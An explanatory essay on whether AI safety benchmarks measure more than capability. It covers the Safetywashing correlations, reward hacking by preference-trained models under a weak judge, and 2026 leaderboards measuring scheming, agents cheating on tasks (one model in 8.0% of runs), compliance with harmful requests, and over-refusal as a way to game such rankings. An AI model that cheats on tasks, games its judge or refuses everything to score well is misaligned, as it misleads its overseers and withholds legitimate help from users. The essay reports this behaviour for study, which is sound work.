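A researcher who raised MT-Bench scores could argue that this was itself alignment progress, since the benchmark measures how well a model gives people what they want. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether benchmarks like this measure anything beyond a model's general capability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, the practice the paper's title refers to.

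The team, led from the Center for AI Safety, gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. They arranged the scores in a matrix $B$ with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weights, $\mathrm{PC}_1$, that spread the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. The capability score of model $i$ is its weighted total:

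$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i$$

With only two tests whose scores rise and fall together, both weights would be about 0.71. A model 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on one test and 0.8 above it on the other would score 0.71 × (1.2 + 0.8), or about 1.4. In the real data, Llama 3 70B scored 4.58 and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between these capability scores and each safety benchmark. They reversed some scales so that a higher number always meant a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse.

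| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that GPT-4 marks highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that visitors vote for | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −31.4% |
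| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena scores had correlations of 79.8% and 61.5% with training compute, almost the same as their correlations with capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that, as goals for developers, the two alignment scores are very similar to ordinary capability benchmarks. TruthfulQA, the best-known truthfulness test, correlated with capability even more strongly than MT-Bench did, so papers that reported it had weaker evidence about honesty than the test's name suggests.

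For comparison, the reported average correlation between one capability test and another is 67.5%. That comparison is slightly unfair, because MT-Bench's 78.7% is a correlation with a composite of 12 tests, which is less noisy than any single test. The composite captures 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests, so a typical test should correlate with it at about $\sqrt{0.708}$, or 84%. MT-Bench is close to that. Chatbot Arena's 62.1% is well below it, although with 26 models the 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 80%. Voters apparently responded to something besides capability, but this need not have been safety, since they also liked length and formatting.

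Ren and colleagues conclude that if larger models will score higher on a benchmark anyway, safety researchers should leave it to the companies building them and work on problems that scale doesn't solve, such as sycophancy, which was worse in the more capable models. Sycophancy's correlation with capability was almost the same among base models (−65.6%), so preference training can't be the whole explanation. By this reasoning, a university group that spent a year raising MT-Bench scores could have expected similar gains from the next generation of base models.

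The paper also describes how work can gain an unearned reputation for safety. Other people may assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants. The paper supports the correlations with data but offers no comparable evidence for this account of motives.

### Objections to the correlations

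In the discussion under a companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, one reader argued that correlation is the wrong measure. If a benchmark's scores run only from 50 to 52 and rise exactly in step with capability, the correlation is perfect, but nobody could advertise a 2-point gain as a breakthrough, and a safety method that added 20 points would stand out. One of the paper's authors largely agreed and said the team had focused on correlations so that it could use one standard measure for all the benchmarks.

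Another reader objected that the correlations describe past models more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. Someone could also lower a correlation by adding models with extra safety training to the sample. The author accepted that the figures don't show causes and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point for working out which problems scale won't solve. The post itself notes that TruthfulQA was less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and predicts a similar change for sycophancy.

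Another limitation of the sample for preference alignment is that all 26 models in the main analysis had already had chat training, so the correlation cannot show how much that training contributed. Chat training more than doubled LLaMA-13B's MT-Bench score, for example, with no increase in size. Ren and colleagues partly address this with a separate analysis of base models, in which MT-Bench had a correlation of 64.2% with capability and some of the best base models beat many chat models. Chat training can therefore raise a given model's score a great deal even if capability explains most of the differences among trained models.

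Academic comparisons of training methods usually keep the base model fixed, which removes most of the differences that Ren and colleagues measured. If SimPO beats DPO on the same Llama model, a larger base model can't be the reason. Ren and colleagues call this practice a weak safeguard, because researchers have drifted away from similar norms once a metric became popular. The Zephyr paper's controlled experiments used one base model, but its headline result was a higher MT-Bench score than Llama 2 Chat 70B, which was built on a different base model.

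Their conclusion about scalable oversight is also open to question. They found correlations with capability of 77.7% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.8% for QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, and concluded that the field's tests simply measure capability. That is true when a model answers the questions alone and is scored on accuracy. But an oversight experiment can use the same questions to test whether a person who doesn't know the answer can reliably get it from a model that does. The correlations don't measure how well a model would do in that role.

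### Safety research with the same tools

Some university groups still studied safety, using the contest's own data and methods. Oh and colleagues used Anthropic's free dialogues to train three small models for harmlessness. They tested whether active preference learning, which chooses the pairs of answers that seem most informative, works better than choosing pairs at random. During training, each model wrote several answers to a prompt, a judge labelled the selected pairs, and DPO updated the model.

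Active selection did not consistently improve win rates, even though each cycle took about 20 times as long. The results for different judges matter more for safety. When DeBERTa, an older and weaker reward model, was the judge, harmlessness win rates often exceeded 90% while average accuracy on seven capability tests fell by more than 10 points. Judged by win rate alone, the training would have looked successful. With stronger judges, win rates were lower and capability scores fell less.

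With Gemma 2B and random selection, the average loss under DeBERTa was 12 points, with a standard deviation of 14 across runs, some of which collapsed. Active selection prevented most of these collapses and reduced the average loss to 0.4 points, but the benefit largely disappeared with the stronger base models.

This study examines reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well with the judge without doing what people wanted. It used small downloadable models, public data and LoRA, so the open resources helped a university group study a safety problem. But it still measured harmlessness as a win rate. A judge can pick the less harmful of two answers even when both are unacceptable.

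Open safety data also existed early. One of the judges in the same study was Beaver-7B, a publicly available safety scorer from *Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper by Dai, Pan and colleagues. The same Peking University group released PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset that labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Separate labels keep a single verdict from hiding a low mark for honesty. So a lack of suitable data can't fully explain why UltraFeedback appears in eight of the twelve papers and safety tests appear in two.

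Length bias is the best example of a safety-relevant research topic that leaderboard competition produced. A longer answer that wins without being better is a small, harmless case of reward hacking, and researchers could study it closely because length is easy to measure. Singhal and colleagues traced the bias from the preference labels to the trained model, and Park and colleagues found it in DPO too. Subtler flaws, such as flattery or false confidence, are much harder to measure, and methods that work for length may not work for them.

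Liu and colleagues describe another line of work that win rates would not have rewarded. Standard DPO treats all labellers as one person with consistent tastes, so the majority's preferences can override everyone else's. Several research teams have changed the training objective to address this. MinMax-DPO, for example, estimates the different types of preference in the data and chooses the model that minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is how far the model falls short of the best one for that group. AlpacaEval cannot measure this benefit because it has one judge and no groups of users.

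More recently, university researchers have applied pairwise comparison to values directly. *EigenBench*, a Cornell project by Chang, Piff and colleagues, has language models judge one another's answers on a quality such as kindness. The verdicts form a matrix, and the ranking is its left principal eigenvector, which gives more weight to judges that rank highly. Suppose two models, A and B, each have one point to divide between A and B. A keeps 0.6 and gives B 0.4, while B gives A 0.7 and keeps 0.3. A's score $a$ and B's score $b$ must then satisfy $a = 0.6a + 0.7b$. If the scores add up to one, A gets about 0.64 and B about 0.36. Using the models as one another's judges removes the dependence on a single company's judge, but if most of them share a mistaken idea of kindness, they will rate one another highly and the ranking will reflect the mistake.

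### Leaderboards for harmful behaviour

By 2026, several organisations had begun to rank models by how badly they behave. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and scheming, and has a public leaderboard. It reports that a general factor explained much of the variation across behaviours, as with general intelligence in people. This factor could turn out to be capability, and the correlations with capability that Ren and colleagues recommend would help to check this.

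The Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked, now ranks leading models on six tests of high-risk behaviour, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) cheat on ordinary tasks. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them.

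Arena has moved in the same direction. It introduced its Alignment Index in October 2026 and published its first safety ranking for agents on 3 December. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations with users. It gave each request five times to each of fifteen open-weight models in an isolated environment without internet access, and other models judged whether the fifteen had helped.

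On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Over five attempts, an average of 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once, compared with 68.3% for M3.1 Flash. If every request to M3.1 Flash had the same 44.2% chance of success on each attempt, about 95% would succeed at least once in five. The model therefore seems to consistently refuse some requests and accept others, which should make its weak points easier to find and fix.

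Agents that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text. This doesn't prove that making agents write first would make them safer, because models that are going to comply anyway are more likely to start with a tool. In 29.5% of cases, the agent used a tool before eventually refusing. A test based only on the final answer would have counted these as clean refusals.

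The safety ranking is a preview and covers no closed models, though Arena plans to test them in the same way. The tests also have no live user who might rephrase a request after a refusal. This makes the ranking further from everyday use than Arena's main agent leaderboard, which Arena designed around people's real work.

Rankings like this could change incentives for developers, since a company whose model complies 12 times as often as a rival's has a clear reason to fix it. The most obvious way to cheat is to refuse too much, because an agent that declined everything would get a perfect result on the 735 requests but be useless. The *Artificial Analysis Safety Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), launched two days before Arena's ranking, addresses this by also testing whether models answer harmless requests. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether models still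 refuse under common attacks.

Academic research may be slower to respond. Comparing two training methods on Arena's test would require 3,675 sandboxed agent sessions for each trained model, whereas AlpacaEval takes 805 single answers and about $10. A smaller test for university use could keep the base model fixed, as the Zephyr recipe does, and mix harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. It would also have to record what the agent did before it refused.
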